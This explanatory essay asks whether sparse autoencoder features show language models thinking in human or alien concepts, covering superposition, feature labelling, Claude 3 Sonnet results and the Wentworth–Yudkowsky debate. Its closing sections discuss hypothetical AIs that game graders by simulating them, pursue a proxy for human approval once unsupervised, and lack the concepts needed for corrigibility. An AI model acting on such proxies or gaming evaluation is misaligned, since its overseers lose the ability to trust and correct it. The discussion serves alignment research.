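# Whether the features found by sparse autoencoders show language models using alien concepts

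## What a dictionary-learned feature is, and what would make a concept alien

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces they can inspect one at a time. They call the pieces features and the full set a dictionary. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have used SAEs to extract millions of features from language models. Many seem to represent things people already have words for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal terms, and mistakes in computer code. Whether this means language models think in roughly human concepts depends on what a feature is and what would count as a concept people do not share.

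### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the activation. Most language models are transformers, in which all the layers work on one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear projection and adds its result back in. In large models the vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

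None of these numbers has to mean anything by itself. Rotating the residual stream's coordinate system and adjusting the layers' weights to match would give a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect the 512th coordinate, for example, to have its own meaning. Neurons inside a layer are more likely to have individual meanings, because each applies its own nonlinear function. Some do respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

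Most interpretability researchers don't think the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text represents an alien concept, though it may look like one. Their interpretation rests on two hypotheses.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. For example, if you take the word vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is near "queen", as if gender were a fixed step in one direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each activation as lying some distance along thousands of such directions at once. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which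 some are. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and several exist. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form is specific enough to be called a hypothesis.

The second hypothesis, superposition, explains how a model could hold more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, so that each was usually zero, the network began to store the others too, at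 angles to one another. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, this interference does little harm, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of it.

On this account, the puzzling neuron contributes to several ordinary directions. The account is plausible, but the evidence just described comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first or the second, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7,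 so training favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that a model does store many sparse directions in few dimensions. Recovering them means working back from a short vector to a much longer list of feature activities. In general that has no unique answer. It becomes feasible if nearly all the entries in the long list are zero, and an SAE relies on exactly this. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, one for each feature i:

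fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

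The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. This version requires each direction dᵢ to have length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

Besides reducing the number of activations, the penalty shrinks those that remain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys many later designs that avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations for each input and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns thresholds and sets any activation below its threshold to zero.

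In an invented example small enough to work by hand, the activation is x = (3, 2, 1) and the dictionary has four features, one more than there are dimensions. Each feature's encoder weight vector equals its direction, and all the constants are zero.

| Feature | Invented label | Direction d | d · x | Activation f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contracts | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | French text | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
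| 3 | cooking | (0, −1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | sport | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is (3, 2, 1) − (3, 1.2, 1.6) = (0, 0.8, −0.6), and its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the loss is 1.5.

From the labels, a researcher would conclude that the token is in a French contract. That may well be right, but the model's next layer receives all of x, including the part that no label covers. A fifth feature pointing along (0, 0.8, −0.6) and active at strength 1 would remove the error and cut the loss to 0.6. If λ were 3, activating that feature at any strength would raise the loss. How much of an activation the labels cover therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

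In the example, the squared error is 1 and the squared length of x is 14, so the two features capture about 93% of it. Explained variance is a similar measure for a large sample, equal to one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

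A feature in this sense is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not also be a unit of the model. Bricken and colleagues chose to stay agnostic about whether models in some basic sense consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They found similar features in different models, which they took as a hint that models do consist of features. Either way, training an SAE already assumes that there is sparse, linear structure to find.

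### How a feature gets its label

Training yields directions without names. To name one, a researcher looks for what the texts on which the feature is most active have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so language models do most of the naming. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated procedure in which one language model reads samples of activating text and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples, and the correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the feature's score. Among the first five features in one of the paper's dictionaries, the one described as the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object",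 scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activity tended to be slightly lower where the actual activity was higher.

The other source of labels is intervention, in which a researcher turns a feature up or down while the model runs and observes how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes, the predicted probability of the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". When Templeton and colleagues clamped their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They had chosen the label using only texts that activate the feature, and they intervened where the feature would normally have been inactive, so the result is additional evidence for the label.

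Two measures describe how well a label fits a feature. Specificity is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. The apostrophe feature responds mostly to apostrophes, so the label "apostrophe" has high specificity. Its sensitivity is lower because the feature is inactive on many apostrophes. Cunningham and colleagues found that other features handle the ones in words like "we'll" and "don't".

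Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because the researcher has to gather text about a concept without favouring the kinds of examples that first suggested the label. Templeton and colleagues report this difficulty and add that many features may represent something more specific than they could tell from their displays. This bears on whether models use alien concepts, because researchers can name a feature after a familiar concept when it fires only where that concept is present, even if it responds to a narrower part of the concept that nobody has understood.

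Lamsiyah and colleagues advise treating any description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behaviour. They also separate claims that people tend to conflate when they label a feature. A feature might predict the sentiment of a review, help a researcher steer the sentiment of the model's output, or represent the model's own judgement of sentiment, and evidence for one of these is not yet evidence for the others. To learn what concepts a model thinks in, we need evidence for the last.

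### Shared, foreign and alien concepts

A feature can lack a good label without being alien. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) provides the clearest vocabulary for describing what would make a feature alien. It gives three conditions, adapted from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, for a pattern of activity to represent a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at the relevant task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent: if a researcher inserts it when the input lacks the property, the model should tend to treat the input as having it. An SAE feature that merely correlates with some property of the text meets only the first condition.

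Ayonrinde and Jaburi then distinguish two sets, the concepts understandable to the machine (C_M) and those understandable to the human interpreter (C_H). Shared concepts belong to both sets, so the model uses them and people already have them. The rest of C_M consists of learnable foreign concepts and alien concepts. Learnable foreign concepts are not intuitive to people, but people could come to understand them with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien only if it cannot effectively be translated into human terms. Alien concepts would undermine interpretability to the extent that the model's computation depends on them.

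*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that models teach people their concepts in conversation, and it measures a person's understanding of a machine concept by how well they predict it on new examples. This offers a practical test of whether a concept is learnable or alien. If the concept is a pattern in chess positions that only a superhuman program exploits, for example, the learner sees a new position and judges whether the pattern is there. Passing the test shows that the concept is learnable, but repeated failure is only evidence that it is alien, since a better teacher or explanation might still succeed.

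The sets also make membership look more clear-cut than it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider a machine concept that a researcher has labelled "sentiment". They don't think the label is bad, but they would prefer a new word, "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. On their view, the machine concept partly overlaps with the human one. If this is usually true, sharing a concept is a matter of degree, and counting familiar labels will overstate how much people and models have in common.

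Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that alien concepts are few or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge within a certain "explanatory complexity class". This form allows humans sufficient time, memory devices and other cognitive tools. In its weak form, humans can understand most of the important behaviour.

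Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. They leave it to others to define the complexity class and to make "most" precise, with variance explained as one possible measure. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs some version of the principle, since researchers could make little progress on a model if they couldn't understand most of its concepts. Even if they are right, a field's need for an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true. Variance explained is also a doubtful measure, because a small share of the variance could account for a large share of what matters for behaviour.

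### What "alien" does not mean

A concept that is missing from a dictionary, or whose feature no one has described yet, is not necessarily alien, since it may be familiar to people. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet in the 34-million-feature dictionary they found features for only about 60% of them. The larger dictionaries contained features for rarer concepts, and the researchers estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

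A concept can take a long time to describe without being alien. One of Templeton and colleagues' features fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions, but not on typing errors in English prose. They call it a code error feature for short, and do not claim that it covers every kind of error. An exact account of when it fires might fill a page, but each line would be ordinary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want new words for such concepts, which would otherwise take a paragraph or a book to explain each time. Extremely long descriptions are harder to classify, because a person might be able to check every line of a ten-thousand-page description and never grasp the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's phrase "effectively untranslatable" leaves unclear whether that concept is alien or just very long to describe.

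The geometry of a representation is a poor guide to whether the concept is alien, because models can represent familiar concepts in unexpected shapes. Lee and colleagues collect cases in which a model represents something without giving it a single direction. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and Llama 3 70B places the elements of the periodic table along a spiral.

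A failed search for a direction can also mean that the researcher looked for a concept close to the one the model uses. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and coworkers on a model trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction, distinguished black stones from white in the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones. The model used a human concept, but not the one researchers first thought of. Conversely, even if a concept has a clean direction, there is no guarantee that any person could learn it.

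There are three main positions on what the readable features show. The first is that language models think mostly in human concepts, and SAEs find familiar features because those are what the models contain. The second is that the readable features are a sample from a conceptual scheme that is foreign as a whole. The third is that much of the familiarity comes from the dictionary and the labelling, so the features provide little evidence about which concepts the model uses.

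## The case that language models think mostly in human concepts

The simplest explanation for why so many features look familiar is that language models have learned roughly the concepts people use. Proponents of this view point to the middle layers of a large model, where its representations should be most abstract. Researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge feature there, close to features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, expected the inside of a language model to be so alien that little of it would translate into human thinking. If he were right, these layers should be mostly unreadable. Proponents think the result is much more likely if models think in terms like ours.

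They also had two reasons to expect it before anyone trained a dictionary, one based on the structure of the world and the other on the data language models learn from.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of mind, given the same world, arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only the few details that matter for predicting the system's effects elsewhere. An astronomer predicting a planet's path can treat its star as a point with a mass, because almost nothing else about the star matters at that distance.

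More exactly, let x be the full state of a system and y the state of something far away. A summary f(x) is a good abstraction if, once you know f(x), the rest of x tells you nothing more about y:

P(y | x) = P(y | f(x))

The summary depends only on x, so the same f has to work for many choices of y. The point-mass star meets this requirement, since it also gives the right answer for comets and other planets.

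The hypothesis is that most physical systems have summaries far simpler than the systems themselves, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide range of learning systems will find approximately the same ones because they are useful for prediction. In a strong version, there is one definitive set of abstractions to find, while in a weaker version there is a limited set of useful ones, and a person and a machine might use different ones from that set.

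Both versions allow different minds to have different concepts. People who have never encountered snow have no reason to have a concept of it, but they would form one quickly if they moved somewhere snowy. Similarly, Wentworth thinks people could learn most of the concepts that AI systems use and people lack, at least until the systems have enough hardware to use concepts that don't fit in a human brain.

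Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, has suggested that models become more and less readable at different stages as they get stronger. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent whole concepts. Models become readable again as their abstractions approach ours, then less readable as their abstractions go beyond ours. A strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that, at least in some domains, this last decline never happens. If Olah is right, researchers could find readable features in today's models and far fewer in later ones.

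### Training on human text

The second argument holds even if the world has no natural divisions. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and what people write depends on the distinctions they draw. Representing what counts as a breach or an insult helps a model predict how a contract dispute or a family argument will continue, so training favours models that represent these things. On this account, language models are in effect distilled from people, and it would be surprising if they didn't share most of our concepts.

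The argument from human text is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis in that it covers fewer systems. Suppose a network learned only from the readings of weather instruments. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that it would develop something like our concepts of a storm and a season, because those summaries are useful for predicting the weather. The argument from human text gives no reason to expect this. It does imply that a language model should have a concept of Capricorn, because people write about it, whether or not it marks any natural division in the world. The weather network has no use for that concept.

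A readable feature in a language model is therefore poor evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis in particular. The Golden Gate Bridge is both a distinct object and a popular subject to write about, so both arguments predict a feature for it. Better evidence would come from systems that learn from something other than text, but results from those systems are mixed. Image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs, for example, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that these networks saw only still pictures, whereas people see objects move, and that the networks' design favours repeating patterns. They may be right, but the hypothesis becomes hard to test if every mismatch can be explained by a difference in data or design.

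The argument from human text doesn't cover any new concepts that models acquire through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs instead of accurate predictions of human writing. Even training on prediction alone can reward distinctions that people rarely draw. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on some strings in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. They couldn't at first see a rule for which strings, but the feature turned out to fire mainly on those that decode to ordinary text characters. People invented both base64 and the code for text characters, and the rule is easy to state. But few people could tell the two kinds of string apart by looking, and the researchers hadn't expected a model to do so.

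### The first readable dictionaries

These arguments gave reasons to expect human concepts in language models, but until 2023 there was little direct evidence from inside the models beyond individual neurons and directions. That year, two projects showed that SAE features are easier to interpret than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They took 150 features from an SAE and 150 directions from each of several other methods, and scored each by how well a language model's description predicted its activity. The alternatives included single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as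 those from independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers. Alternatively, they suggest, later features may be harder to describe automatically because they are more complex and often best explained by their effect on the output, which the describing model was not given. Either way, the clearest result came from the layers closest to the raw text, where familiar labels are least surprising.

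"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. It took sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", made a second version with a different name in place of Bob, and copied feature activations from the second version into the first. Bringing the model's prediction close to its prediction for the second version took fewer edits with these features than with principal components. The information the model used for this task was concentrated in relatively few features.

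Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, mostly through a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

The researchers had picked this feature partly because it is easy to check. To assess typical features, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activity, because many neurons seem to respond to one concept if you look only at their strongest activations. He scored each interpretation out of 14, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the activating text and the next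 tokens that the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't even form a hypothesis about it. The median for features, which he scored separately at different levels of activity, was 12.

The gap is very large, and the blinding rules out the most obvious bias. But the only rater had helped write the scoring rules, and the model was tiny. The scores also measure whether a person can form a clear and specific hypothesis, not whether people already use the concept. One of the larger dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Such a feature could score well even though few people have a separate concept of the mathematical "the".

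The features might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. The conclusion is reasonable, though it depends on their own inspection of the features rather than a blind rating like Jermyn's.

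### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model contains very little information about the world, so its features could not show much about abstract concepts. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 are the main evidence for the view that large models think in human terms.

Some of the features respond to the same concept in very different forms. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on average in each. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on the model's activity on text. A feature for software backdoors, which are hidden ways of getting past security, also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.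 A person might well group these things together, though they share no words or visual details.

Some features are less general. Features for elements of Python code also activated on Java, a related programming language, but not on more distant ones like Haskell. The researchers expected abstract features to span many programming languages, but they had found only one concrete example, the code error feature.

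The interventions are evidence that the labels describe more than the input. When the researchers turned the code error feature up on a program without bugs, the model made up an error message. When they turned it strongly down on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this feature on, the model treated code that didn't involve addition as if it did. This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition for representing a property, that the pattern must be able to misrepresent.

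In one case, the features also match the steps a person might take to answer a question. The model had to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The five features whose removal most reduced its preference for Sacramento over Albany were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. For some other prompts, the most important features mainly concerned the words in the input or output, with no interesting steps in between.

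The last piece of evidence is how the features are arranged. The researchers found that the closeness of features' directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the foot of the bridge. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still. The features around one for immunology form clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal immunity off to one side. Near a feature for inner conflict, the features for balancing tradeoffs are close to those for opposing principles and further from those for guilt and reluctance.

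An SAE learns its directions without any labels, so the labels people later give them can't explain why related features sit close together. But related things tend to appear in similar texts, and simple word vectors already showed the same kind of grouping a decade earlier. The grouping is good evidence that the model has learned the associations in human writing, and weaker evidence about how it reasons with them.

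Templeton and colleagues don't conclude that Claude thinks in human concepts. They chose many of their examples by searching for interesting features, and their dictionaries left part of the variance unexplained. But when 100 random features were compared with 100 random neurons, automatic descriptions predicted the activity of the features significantly better than that of the neurons, so the features' advantage isn't limited to the chosen examples.

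### Newer dictionaries

Researchers have since released large collections of dictionaries for the open model families Gemma, Llama and Qwen. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most recent collections, trained on three Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions. Each dictionary for the smallest model has about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the total reaches millions because the collection has separate dictionaries for three places in each layer.

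Despite the title, He and colleagues mostly test how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations and preserve the model's performance. They leave broader tests of whether the features are interpretable to future work. In their one case study, they used a request for hacking instructions, paired with a refusal, to find a feature that is active when the model refuses, then added that feature's direction to the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, this raised the refusal rate from 68.5% to 95% on one set of unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% on safe prompts. Adding a random feature's direction instead lowered the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts to about 2%.

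The feature clearly affects refusals, but the measure counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A feature that only made the model more apologetic might also score well. The experiment shows that researchers can steer another, newer model with SAE features, but it adds little evidence that the features match human concepts.

Features also resemble one another across models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features from different models by when they activate. In middle layers, the geometric relations among matched features were more similar across models than those among randomly paired features. They first removed pairs that respond to things like punctuation and pairs whose most activating tokens had nothing in common, so the result is less representative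 of whole dictionaries. This similarity suggests that features aren't accidents of a single training run, but it doesn't show that they are human concepts, since two models trained on similar text could learn the same alien concept.

### From readable features to human concepts

The conclusion that language models think mostly in human concepts follows from these results only if five disputed premises are true.

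1. The features are units of the model as well as of the SAE, so the model itself draws the distinctions that the features draw. Critics who think the dictionary supplies the concepts reject this.
2. The labels are accurate. A feature is active when its concept is present and inactive when it is not, and the boundary falls where people would put it. Disputes over how well descriptions predict activity bear on this premise, and so do disputes over whether features split and absorb one another along human lines.
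3. The readable features are representative of everything the model represents. Those who see them as a sample from a foreign conceptual scheme deny this, and they can point to the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct.
4. The model combines its concepts in roughly the way people do. Cases in which familiar features take part in unfamiliar computations count against this.
5. What is true of the model's concepts in general is also true of those that guide its goals. Critics who are mainly concerned with controlling AI systems consider this the least safe assumption.

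The experiments support some of these premises better than others. Interventions give the first premise some support, since changing a feature often changes the output in the way its label suggests. But this doesn't show that the feature is a unit the model itself uses, because changing a direction that overlaps with several such units could have the same effect.

The third premise has much less support. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. If the concepts that appear most often in human writing are also the ones people know best, dictionaries will find a model's familiar concepts first, whatever its other concepts are like.

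If the first two premises hold for even a fair number of features, then language models have many human concepts, whatever other concepts they have. This is a weaker conclusion than that models think mostly in human concepts, but proponents argue that it may be enough for some purposes.

### If the model has our concepts and others too

Proponents argue that a model with all of our concepts and many that we lack could still understand what we want, just as a chemist who distinguishes hundreds of salts has no trouble when a cook asks for salt.

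A model can also have a human concept without a separate feature for it, as long as it can express the concept by combining a few of its features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, which together pick out New York City.

The reply is plausible, but it only helps with communication in one direction. A person may be unable to follow a model's reasoning if it depends on concepts that only the model has, just as the cook may be unable to follow the chemist's. A model could also understand what people want without wanting it. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are very likely natural abstractions, but he is less certain that human values are, partly because they differ so much between cultures. Critics add that finding some overlap between a model's concepts and ours is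 far from showing that they match where it matters for controlling the model.

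## The case that the readable features sit inside a foreign conceptual scheme

The second view holds that a language model has learned some of our concepts, but that much of its thinking, perhaps including the part that determines how it acts, uses concepts we don't have. Many of the familiar features may be real, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the model. The oldest arguments for this view predate SAEs and start from what training rewards and what a stronger mind would find useful. The best experimental evidence comes from chess.

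### Yudkowsky's prediction

The prediction that proponents of the first view quote against Yudkowsky comes from his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use, and he applied this to an existing language model, OpenAI's GPT-3. He said nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, partly because nobody could read its weights, but also because they very likely contained something "incredibly alien – nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking".

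Yudkowsky gives no argument for this in the item itself, but the previous item on his list suggests one. Words trace only the surface of human thought, so no collection of text contains the processes underneath. A system that learns from the text has to produce it some other way. If the system becomes powerful enough to do this very well, Yudkowsky expects it to contain an intelligence that understands people but does not think as they do. If he is right, training on human text does not by itself show that a model uses human concepts, because two minds can produce the same sentences by different means.

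Yudkowsky's prediction, taken literally, has done badly. Claude 3 Sonnet is much more capable than GPT-3, and features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside would translate well. They don't completely refute him, since a model could have some translatable parts and still reason in a way nobody could follow. The features' labels may also be less accurate than they look. Leo Gao, who trained SAEs on GPT-4, thinks many people heavily overrate how well anyone can explain the features.

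### The concepts that matter for control

In June 2024, soon after the Claude 3 Sonnet results, Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which he looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would turn them into Yudkowsky's. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in the places that matter.

Wentworth then worked out what would follow if the hypothesis failed so badly that human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own terms. The AI couldn't reliably follow instructions as we mean them, because it couldn't represent what we mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "humans", and it might replace us with something that used fewer resources and that we wouldn't call human. Interpretability would give researchers weak correlations that break in new situations.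 Wentworth calls this scenario an oversimplification and considers it more realistic to worry that a translation exists but is very long, so that people would need great precision to instil it.

He thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he gives only perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point. His median expectation is that most human concepts have fairly short translations into a strong AI's terms.

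Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more graded position than he had taken in 2022. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that any mind has to predict. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

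His example is the concept "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on how much effort the reader needs, and an AI might have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, and have no general notion of easiness. He adds that "easy to understand" may still be general enough to map onto the AI's concepts. He argues that human values are heavily reflective in this sense, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. So even if an AI shares our concept of electrons, that is little evidence that it shares the concepts people would need in order to control it.

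One commenter cited the Claude 3 Sonnet results as nearly conclusive evidence for Wentworth's side, but many of the best-known features are for things like bridges, diseases and chemical elements, where Yudkowsky's later position predicts overlap. The features for guilt and inner conflict are closer to what is in dispute. But guilt appears in the text a language model processes mainly as a fact about the people described, so a feature that tracks their guilt may play no part in how the model evaluates its own actions.

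A good reply to part of this is that human behaviour, like human values, depends on what humans are like inside, so knowing the values helps to predict the behaviour. One commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. A model could learn our reflective concepts this way, as facts about us, without having anything similar of its own.

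If so, the dispute is more about whether anyone can make a model act on the concept than about whether the model has it. Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about the first question. Even if a manageable translation exists, he doubts that machine learning can robustly aim an AI at it. Wentworth didn't think they disagreed on this, since he doesn't expect current training methods to do it either. Yudkowsky has since developed the broader worry in a book with Nate Soares. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay critical of the book, takes one of the book's central arguments to be that AIs built with machine learning will be too alien to be safe, which is more a claim about motives than about concepts.

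The 2024 position is more plausible than the 2022 one, but it's harder to test. Finding features for electrons or bridges wouldn't count against it, however many there were. The relevant evidence would be about how a model represents its own options, limits and aims, and even there it's unclear how much difference would be too much. Another commenter asked whether two people would be dangerously misaligned by this standard, since no two people's concepts have exactly the same boundaries. The usual answer is that people differ much less from one another than from an AI because they share a brain architecture. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much difference would be dangerous.

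### A mind that models people as quantum fields

The second main argument is that an AI could predict people accurately without thinking in anything like our terms. Playing devil's advocate in the same thread, Wentworth gave the example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic objects of particle physics. People would appear in its simulation as patterns in the fields, so it could work out what they will say and do without using the concept of a person. To instruct it in its own terms, we would have to specify what we want at the level of the fields.

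A commenter objected that such an AI could surely answer physics exam questions and would use human concepts to do so. Wentworth replied that it wouldn't need them, because it could simulate the grader and output whatever answer the grader would mark as correct. In his view, human concepts would work less well for this than the simulator the AI already had.

Wentworth argues that an AI's concepts matter even if it does everything we ask, because its goal is also represented in those concepts. Suppose its owners ask it to run a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. While they are there to react, it can get the right answer by predicting their reactions. When it later has to act with nobody there to approve or object, "accept" means whatever stood in for acceptance during training. Another commenter suggests that this stand-in could be something like the sound waves in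 one part of a particular room, which matched a person's judgements only while the person was in it.

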